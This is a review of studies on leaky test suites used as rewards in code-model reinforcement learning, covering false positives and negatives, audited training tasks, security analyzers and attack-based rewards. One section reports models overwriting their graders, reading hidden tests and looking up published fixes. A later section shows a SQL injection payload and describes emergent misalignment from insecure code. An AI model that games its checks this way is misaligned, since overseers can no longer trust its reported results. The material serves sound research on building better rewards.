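*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) examines how errors in a real test suite affect training. Zhang used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks. He rewarded one version for passing MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, and each version had five runs of 400 steps with different random seeds.

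Zhang then tested both versions on 128 other MBPP tasks and 164 HumanEval+ tasks, always using the extra tests. The version trained on the stricter tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Before the experiment, Zhang had decided to count a gap of up to 1.5 points as harmless, and the whole interval is well within that limit.

The limit is generous, though, because training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+. Gains that small leave little room for the test suite to affect the outcome.

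Training with the weaker tests did not measurably lower the final score, but it rewarded many wrong programs. The model trained on them earned 8.37 points more reward during training but did no better on new tasks. Zhang found 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, checked them all against written rules, and confirmed that 1,342 (47.57%) were wrong.

In most of the other cases, the stricter tests were wrong. Some rejected correct code, and others used inputs that the task didn't allow. The share judged wrong started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more of these defects. The 95% confidence interval is also wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the wrong programs cluster in a few tasks.

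The experiment compares a test suite that misses many bugs with one that catches more but also rejects some correct programs. Those rejections may have held back the model trained on the stricter tests. But the final evaluation used the same kind of test, which should have favored that model.

Zhang could predict where the false positives would occur. Before training, the original model wrote 16 programs per task, and Zhang recorded how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the 77 training tasks where at least one program did this, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Repairing the tests for 18 tasks would remove about half of the false positives.

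### Inherited errors or new ones

The model might already have been writing these wrong programs before reinforcement learning, in which case the weak tests merely failed to remove them. Or it might have learned to write them during training because they passed the tests.

The evidence favors the first explanation. False positives made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. They also didn't look like deliberate tricks, since all 55 wrong programs on the task with the most persistent errors were different.

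The experiment included two other small models, from DeepSeek and Llama, and in 11 cases programs for a task kept producing the same wrong output. Zhang sampled new programs for these tasks from the models as they were before training, and looked at those that passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. In 9 of the 11 cases, the same wrong output was at least as common among these programs as it was after training.

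The wrong programs did not become more common, which is perhaps surprising. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so the reward favored only wrong code in those groups. Longer training might have had more effect. Zhang ran the two other models for 800 steps and again found no increase, but for the Llama model, the statistical test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

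Reinforcement learning with weak tests can therefore leave old mistakes in place while the measured reward goes up. Zhang did not search the training data for the same errors, so the result doesn't prove that the mistakes came from buggy training files.

The experiment also gives little reason to think stricter tests would have removed the mistakes. During training, 50.0% of the first model's programs passed both sets of tests, and 50.4% of the second model's programs passed the extra tests. A larger model trained for longer might respond more strongly to stricter tests.

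Training on the weak tests may also lower scores on the kinds of task where those tests accept incorrect programs. On the 47 held-out MBPP tasks with false positives before training, the Qwen model trained on the original tests scored 1.60 points lower than its counterpart. But five tasks account for 60% of that difference, and the DeepSeek model trained on the original tests scored higher than its counterpart.

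A language model that reads the code could catch some of what the tests miss. In a separate exploratory study, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to tell false positives from correct programs without running them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.89 on the small model's programs but only 0.62 on its own. Another model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, scored about as low on DeepSeek's programs. Stronger models' mistakes therefore seem harder for any reader to spot, and having a different model check them may not help much.

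### Tests that reject correct fixes

Software-engineering tasks, unlike MBPP's short functions, usually take their tests from the pull request that fixed the issue. The programmer who wrote the tests already knew the solution and may have tested details that the issue doesn't mention. Dataset builders accept a task after checking that its tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference fix, but this check doesn't show whether other correct fixes would pass.

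Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, looked for unfair tests in SWE-Gym, a widely used training collection. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined each check in the tests that a fix must pass. If either model flagged a check as possibly unfair, each model wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix on that point, then ran the tests on it. The task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected a fix that the model that wrote it judged reasonable. In disputed cases, the two models reviewed each other's work.

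Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) had tests that rejected a correct fix. About half of these faulty tasks tested behavior that wasn't requested in the issue. Others required an exact phrase or a particular function name. In one task, the issue specified that removing a nonexistent permission should raise an error, but the tests also required a specific error message. Qwen3.5-9B failed all eight attempts. After the researchers added one sentence with the message, the model succeeded in seven.

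The true share may be somewhat lower than 55%. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspect checks without knowing the models' verdicts, and agreed that in 33 of them the issue did not specify what the check required.

Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, assuming they are too hard or ambiguous, as OpenAI did for Codex. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that Qwen3.5-9B never solved had faults that adding to the issue text couldn't fix, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Dropping the unsolved tasks therefore looks like an effective remedy.

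Removing the unsolved tasks would change little, because GRPO learns by comparing the rewards for different attempts at the same task, and those rewards are equal when every attempt fails. It would eliminate 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the groups of attempts at faulty tasks from which the model learns. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves contributed about a fifth of all the groups with unequal rewards.

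One of these tasks shows how the model can learn to match wording that the issue never specified. The issue asked for a warning about an outdated way of calling a function in the pandas library, but the tests required the exact sentence that the pandas developers had used. In one group of eight attempts, every program added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced that sentence, and four others failed only because they used different words.

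A model is more likely to produce the exact sentence if it has seen the pandas source code. Rewards of this kind may therefore encourage recall of the training data, which also leads models to repeat old bugs. No study in this section measured that effect.

### Training on audited tasks

The researchers removed or repaired the faulty tasks and published the remaining 1,087 as SWE-Gym-Verified. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks:

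- Original tasks, with their issues and tests unchanged.
- Original tasks without any that the model never solved, replaced by others that it sometimes solved.
- Audited tasks from SWE-Gym-Verified, matched to the first set in difficulty.
- The same audited tasks with extra tests to catch wrong patches.

The table gives the average pass@1 over three runs on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark.

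| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. With three runs each, the results overlap on both benchmarks, but every run on audited tasks had a higher average score across the two than every run on original tasks. This is reasonable evidence that false negatives do harm in practice, even though they only delayed learning in the arithmetic experiments.

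The gain could have come from removing misleading rewards, or from replacing faulty tasks that the model couldn't learn to solve with hard ones that it could. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Only 42 tasks in the audited set had a repaired description, so the experiment mostly tests replacing faulty tasks.

### Adding tests against wrong patches

The last row of the table covers false positives, which are wrong patches that pass the tests. The untrained model wrote 1,854 different patches that passed on the audited tasks. Both language models judged 26.1% of these wrong and supplied a short program that demonstrated the fault. One of these patches, to pandas, fixed the reported problem but ignored one of the function's options. The evidence was inconclusive for another 37.3% of the passing patches.

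This count includes only patches that break something that used to work, so it leaves out incomplete fixes. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches judged wrong. One agreed that 10 were wrong, and the other agreed that 12 were.

The researchers turned the demonstrations into 493 new tests for 143 of the 512 tasks. The new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample of patches that had passed during training. Training with the new tests lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified by 0.1 points and raised the score on SWE-bench Pro by 1.1 points, but three runs were too few to detect differences this small.

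These scores couldn't have shown whether the model wrote fewer wrong patches, because the benchmarks' tests also accept many wrong patches. Suppose two models each pass 60 of 100 tasks, but 15 of the first model's passing patches are wrong and only 5 of the second's. The first has fixed 45 issues and the second 55, yet both score 60%. If a model learns to write a correct patch where it used to write a wrong one that passed, its score doesn't change.

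A more direct comparison also found that training with the extra tests made little difference. On the 143 tasks, the extra tests lowered the reward during training by about 13 points. When the researchers applied the same tests to patches from the runs trained without them, the reward fell by about as much. In the two runs compared, training with the extra tests made the model pass them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often.

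This is one of the few measurements of whether penalizing a specific set of wrong programs makes them rarer, and the effect was close to zero. But the model trained on each task only two or three times, with eight attempts each time, so it had little chance to learn from the new tests.

In a larger experiment, *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit. The researchers examined 17,861 tasks from three collections, including R2E-Gym. A language model wrote plausible but wrong patches from the issue text alone, and on 5,351 tasks (30%) such a patch earned the full reward. The researchers strengthened the tests for most of these and trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of the tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

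The model reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps with the stronger tests, but never got above 55.5% in 350 steps with the original ones.

Two differences could explain why this experiment found a gain and the SWE-Gym one didn't. In this experiment, every task had tests known to be too weak, compared with about a quarter of the tasks in the SWE-Gym experiment, and the training lasted longer.

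The training procedure may also have increased the gain. Liu and colleagues stopped using a task once all eight attempts in a group had passed. By step 250, they had dropped 40.9% of the tasks under the original tests and 29.0% under the stronger ones. The model hadn't really solved some of the tasks dropped early under the original tests. The stronger tests kept those tasks in training, which could raise the score even if penalizing wrong patches had no effect.

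Most comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* also rest on a single run. In the SWE-Gym study, three runs on the same original tasks scored between 58.1% and 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified, so chance could account for much of a 3.6-point difference. Because the evaluation used the benchmark's original tests, it too can count wrong patches as correct when they pass.

### Deliberate exploitation of tests

The wrong programs discussed so far look like real attempts to solve the task. A model can also earn the reward without working out a solution, for example by returning the expected outputs for known test inputs, changing the grading program, or finding the published solution.

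Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B 60 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Pro with the usual setup, in which the agent can reach the internet and the repository's later history. In 19 attempts, it looked up the fix or read the hidden tests. Its success rate was 65%. When the researchers blocked access to both the internet and the later history, the success rate was 50% and they found no such behavior.

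Models can come to rely on this behavior during reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Phi-4-mini, a small model, could overwrite its grader. It ended up doing so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Models seem most likely to cheat when honest attempts rarely earn a reward. Tests that reject correct fixes make those rewards rarer, so false negatives may encourage cheating as well as slow down learning.

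A model can also learn to cheat from its training data, much as it learns bugs. In another study in the review, only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. They cheated on 80% to 90% of attempts at the peak, compared with the roughly 1% expected from imitation alone.

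Restricting what a model can access during training helps. In one set of agent tasks covered by the review, securing the graders cut exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. Such measures don't stop a model from writing a program that hard-codes the expected outputs. That program would pass its tests, and because it contains none of the known buggy lines, it would also lower the bug reproduction rate. Running it on inputs the model couldn't have seen would reveal the problem.

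## Defects that ordinary tests do not reveal

A program can pass every functional test and still be insecure, break under conditions the tests don't create, or be hard to maintain.

### A query that works for ordinary users

The function below looks up a user in a database by building a query in SQL, a language for database commands.

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    """Return the rows for the user with this name."""
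    query = f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

For the name `ana`, the condition in the query is `name = 'ana'`, and the function correctly returns Ana's row. But in an attack called SQL injection, a visitor can type `' OR '1'='1` into the name field, which turns the condition into `name = '' OR '1'='1'`. The second half is always true, so the function returns every user in the database.

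The safe version is `db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,)).fetchall()`. The database treats whatever fills the question mark as a value and never as part of the command.

A test that looks up `ana` accepts both versions, so neither a filter nor a reward based on it favors the safe one.

The reward can even favor the unsafe version. The comma in `(name,)` is easy to forget, and without it Python's SQLite library reads `ana` as three separate values and raises an error. Suppose the model makes this mistake in 10% of its attempts at the safe version. If it writes the unsafe version with probability *b*, its average reward is

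0.9(1 − *b*) + *b* = 0.9 + 0.1*b*,

which is highest when it always writes the unsafe version.

A test with the name O'Brien would expose the weakness by accident, because the apostrophe ends the quoted text early and the query fails. Other defects are harder to trigger. A web request without a timeout works until a server does not respond, and a file opened without a stated encoding may be read correctly on one machine and wrongly on another. An `if` statement whose two branches do the same thing gives the right result on every input, so no functional test can catch it.

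Coding agents often write code that works but is not secure. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 186 repository tasks that cover 77 kinds of security weakness. Patches from agents using DeepSeek-V4-Pro met the functional standard on 81.9% of tasks and the security standard on 20.8%.

### Cleaning the data with a static analyzer

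A static analyzer can flag the query above from its text alone. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) used the analyzer Semgrep to clean a training set of 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions, and another 0.84% had syntax errors.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on the full set and another on the set without these functions. Each model then wrote functions from the same 551,641 descriptions. In this experiment, removing syntax errors slightly reduced invalid output, but the effect on flagged code was much larger. The counts in the last four rows of the table follow from the totals and percentages in the paper.

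| Result | Full training set | Cleaned training set | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated functions with a flagged issue | 5.85% | 2.16% | −63% |
| HumanEval pass@1 | 51% | 50% | not significant |
| Maintainability issues | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
| Best-practice issues | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
| Security issues | 5,000 | 2,800 | −45% |
| Correctness issues | 1,900 | 1,300 | −32% |

This is strong evidence that models learn flaws from their training data, since the two models had the same starting point, settings and prompts. The cleaned set was about 6% smaller, and the researchers didn't train a third model on a random sample of the same size. But losing 6% of the data at random would hardly cut flagged output by more than half. Improta and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which adding more vulnerable functions to a small training set led to more vulnerable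 output.

Most of the issues that disappeared in the drop from 5.85% to 2.16% concerned maintainability and coding conventions. Security and correctness issues, which are closer to the bugs in `find_user` and `tail`, fell by less, so the drop is weaker evidence of improved security than it seems.

Flaws also appeared at different rates in the model's output than in the data. Two of the most common issues in its output, method calls without parentheses and pointless `if` statements, are rare in code written by people.

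### Using the same analyzer to clean and to score

Semgrep both flagged the functions to remove and evaluated the results. A model trained on the cleaned data could therefore score better by writing flaws in forms that Semgrep doesn't detect.

Suppose 10% of the database queries in a training set are unsafe. The analyzer used to clean the set detects the 6% that insert the user's text in one way and misses the 4% that insert it in another. Removing the detected queries leaves 4 unsafe queries in every 94, or 4.3%. If the model's output matches the proportions in its training data, cleaning lowers the true rate of unsafe queries from 10% to 4.3%, while the analyzer shows a fall from 6% to zero.

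Two of the researchers checked 400 of Semgrep's warnings and judged 97.75% correct. This suggests that few of the warnings were false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many flaws Semgrep missed.

A correct warning can also be unimportant. For a task that asked for a hash of a vehicle's listing number, the model trained on the full set used MD5 and the other model used SHA-256. Both functions do what the description asks. MD5 is unsafe for digital signatures, but whether that matters for a column of listing numbers depends on how the program uses them.

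In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran a smaller version of this experiment with CodeT5 and the analyzer Bandit, which flagged 6,965 of 113,811 Python functions, about 6%. They trained one model on all the functions and another on only the unflagged ones, then gave both models five prompts on security-sensitive tasks.

By Xia and Alalfi's grading, each model wrote one correct function, one that needed small corrections and three that didn't work. The models differed in security only on a function that checks whether a user exists. The model trained on all the functions inserted the username into the query as text, as `find_user` does, and the other model used placeholders. Xia and Alalfi call this weak evidence for cleaning, which is fair, since a single pair of outputs could differ by chance.

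The published outputs also show that a clean security report is little evidence that code works. The function with placeholders runs its query and returns `True` without checking whether the query found anyone. In another task, the model trained on all the data read a file into `data` but returned `self.data`, and the researchers graded this as correct.

### Scoring security by running the code

A better test of cleaning selects the training data with one method and scores the model with another. Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Secure-Instruct*. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 15,600 secure code examples, keeping only those in which two analyzers, CodeQL and SonarQube, found no vulnerability. They fine-tuned four models on the examples and scored the models with two benchmarks. CWEBench uses CodeQL again, while CWEval runs the models' code on functional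 and security tests. Each cell gives the score before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | No flaw found by CodeQL | Passes security tests | Passes security and functional tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-7B | 47.6% → 69.8% | 17.8% → 33.7% | 8.9% → 22.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.5% → 66.4% | 20.4% → 27.9% | 12.5% → 18.3% |
| StarCoder-1B | 55.4% → 67.5% | 16.2% → 15.5% | 6.1% → 7.4% |
| CodeGen2-7B | 48.8% → 57.0% | 17.9% → 16.4% | 7.4% → 7.5% |

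According to CodeQL, all four models improved by at least 8 points. In tests that ran the code, two models improved and the other two did slightly worse on security. So some of the gains in analyzer scores are real, but an analyzer score alone doesn't show which ones.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the analyzers, because it has no model trained on unfiltered examples from the same two language models. Some of the improvement may come from imitating stronger models. Pass@1 on HumanEval, which measures functional correctness, rose for three models and fell from 11.7% to 10.9% for StarCoder.

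Other methods show a wider gap between the two kinds of score. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three models, each trained separately with SafeCoder, which uses fixes for real vulnerabilities, and with ProSec, which uses preference training. In all six cases, the share of safe code rose on CyberSecEval, which checks the text of the code, and fell on CWEval, which runs it. SafeCoder raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's safety score from 61.5% to 67.9% on CyberSecEval but lowered it from 33.6% to 19.5% on CWEval.

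The likely reason is that training damaged the models' ability to write working programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's functional score on CWEval fell from 60.2% to 41.3% after SafeCoder training. A broken program usually fails a security test that requires it to do something, but it may contain nothing that an analyzer would flag, as with an empty function.

### Attacks as a reward

A developer can also make a security flaw visible during training by attacking the program and recording what happens. Le and colleagues built FALCON, a system that does this in three steps.

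1. A language model writes short attack scripts, called probes, that call the program with hostile input. The probes don't state what the correct result should be.
2. A sandbox runs each probe and records the program's output, errors and side effects.
3. Fixed rules look for signs of harm in this record, such as a crash or a leaked secret.

For `find_user`, a probe could put a secret marker in another user's row and then search for `' OR '1'='1`. If the marker appears in the result, the attack has worked. Rewriting the query in a form that an analyzer doesn't recognise wouldn't hide the flaw from the probe, because the marker would still appear.

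A badly written probe can produce false evidence, for example by printing the secret itself. FALCON therefore discards any probe that replaces the function under attack or performs the harmful step on its own.

Le and colleagues used GRPO to train two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 655 tasks. Half of the reward was the share of unit tests passed, and half was a security score. They compared FALCON's security score with one from a static analyzer (REAL), one from a model trained to judge code by reading it (SecCodePRM), and combinations of these. The table gives the share of 164 new tasks on which the program passed both functional and security tests. Training did not use these tests.

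| Source of the security score | 3B model | 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

In experiments with three runs per setting, every version with executed attacks beat every version without them. For the smaller model, the rewards from REAL and SecCodePRM kept rising during training while performance on the new tasks fell. The model was learning to earn higher rewards without writing more code that was both secure and correct.

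No version was trained on unit tests alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much attacks add to a reward based on unit tests. The combined score also doesn't show whether FALCON led because its programs had fewer vulnerabilities or because more of them worked.

The reward formula makes the second possibility serious. The security score is 0 if a probe exposes a violation and 1 otherwise, even if the probes are inconclusive. A vulnerable program that passes all its unit tests earns 0.5, and so does a harmless program that passes none. Only a program that passes all its unit tests and shows no violation when probed earns the full reward of 1.

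Like unit tests, the probes have gaps. A model wrote them once, before training, after reading the untrained model's solutions. As the programs change during training, the same probes may no longer test their weak points, and Le and colleagues warn that reusing them could encourage the model to specialise in passing those particular probes.

FALCON's fixed rules are accurate once an attack has reached its target. On runs that used CWEval's own test inputs, they missed 2.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe cases. CodeQL missed 66.4% and wrongly flagged 18.0%. This comparison favors FALCON because the benchmark supplied the inputs, and finding an input that exposes a flaw is often the hard part.

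The same researchers also used FALCON to help existing models repair their code without training them. Over five rounds on CWEval, GPT-5.4 mini's share of programs that were both correct and secure rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. When a model instead wrote complete security tests with expected outputs, the share of programs that passed those tests rose by 11.8 points, but the share that was actually correct and secure fell by 1.7 points. Attack scripts don't include expected outputs, so they avoid errors in them.

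In the repository tasks, where separate functional scores are available, FALCON's feedback raised the security pass rate by 3.2 to 5.0 points and the functional pass rate by 0.7 to 2.5 points. Security therefore improved on these tasks without making the code less likely to work, but the models received FALCON's feedback while they worked.

### The cost to working code

Training can also improve security without executing attacks, with a modest downside. SecCoderX, a method proposed by Wu and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning with a reward from a model that looks for vulnerabilities by reading the code. It runs no unit tests during training. To protect functionality, it rewards programs that stay close in length and structure to what the code model would have written before this training.

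| Model, on CWEval | Safe code | Functional score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-7B | 23.5% → 24.4% | 42.5% → 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 32.8% → 42.0% | 59.1% → 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 33.6% → 38.7% | 60.2% → 56.1% |

Both Qwen models became safer and lost a few points of functionality, far fewer than with SafeCoder or ProSec. Removing the vulnerability reward from the 7B model's training raised its functional score by 3.4 points and lowered its safety score by 6.0, averaged over two benchmarks. This suggests that the reward causes part of the loss in functionality. Adding unit tests to the reward might reduce that loss, but writing them for 24,000 varied training tasks would have taken a lot of work.

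A security reward has no effect if its checker never finds anything. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward that gives 60% of the weight to functional tests and 40% to Bandit. In a pilot evaluation, Bandit found no problems in any generated program, so every program received the full 40%. That constant cancels out under GRPO, leaving only the functional reward.

Fuzzing could find flaws that a fixed set of attacks misses. Le and colleagues cite AutoSafeCoder, a system that combines fuzzing with static review, but it checks code as a model writes it and doesn't train the model.

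None of these experiments traced the vulnerabilities in a model's output to its original training data. A lower vulnerability rate after training with attacks therefore does not show whether the model had learned those vulnerabilities from old code.

### Effects beyond programming

Fine-tuning on insecure code can also change how a model behaves outside programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. After learning to write insecure code without warning the user, a model may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that roughly 20% of GPT-4o's answers and 50% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment scores in all four model families it tested, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that the effect was generally stronger in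 larger models and close to zero in the smallest. A filter that checks only whether code works would keep insecure code that does, and mixing that code with harmless data may only hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture containing 20% insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when told to format its answers as Python strings. Some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the mixture was insecure code. Insecure code is rarer still in ordinary training data, with security warnings on only about 1% of the functions that Improta and colleagues collected. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites the objection that fine-tuning on such narrow data does not realistically represent full training, so it remains unclear how much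 the insecure code in a normal corpus contributes to emergent misalignment.
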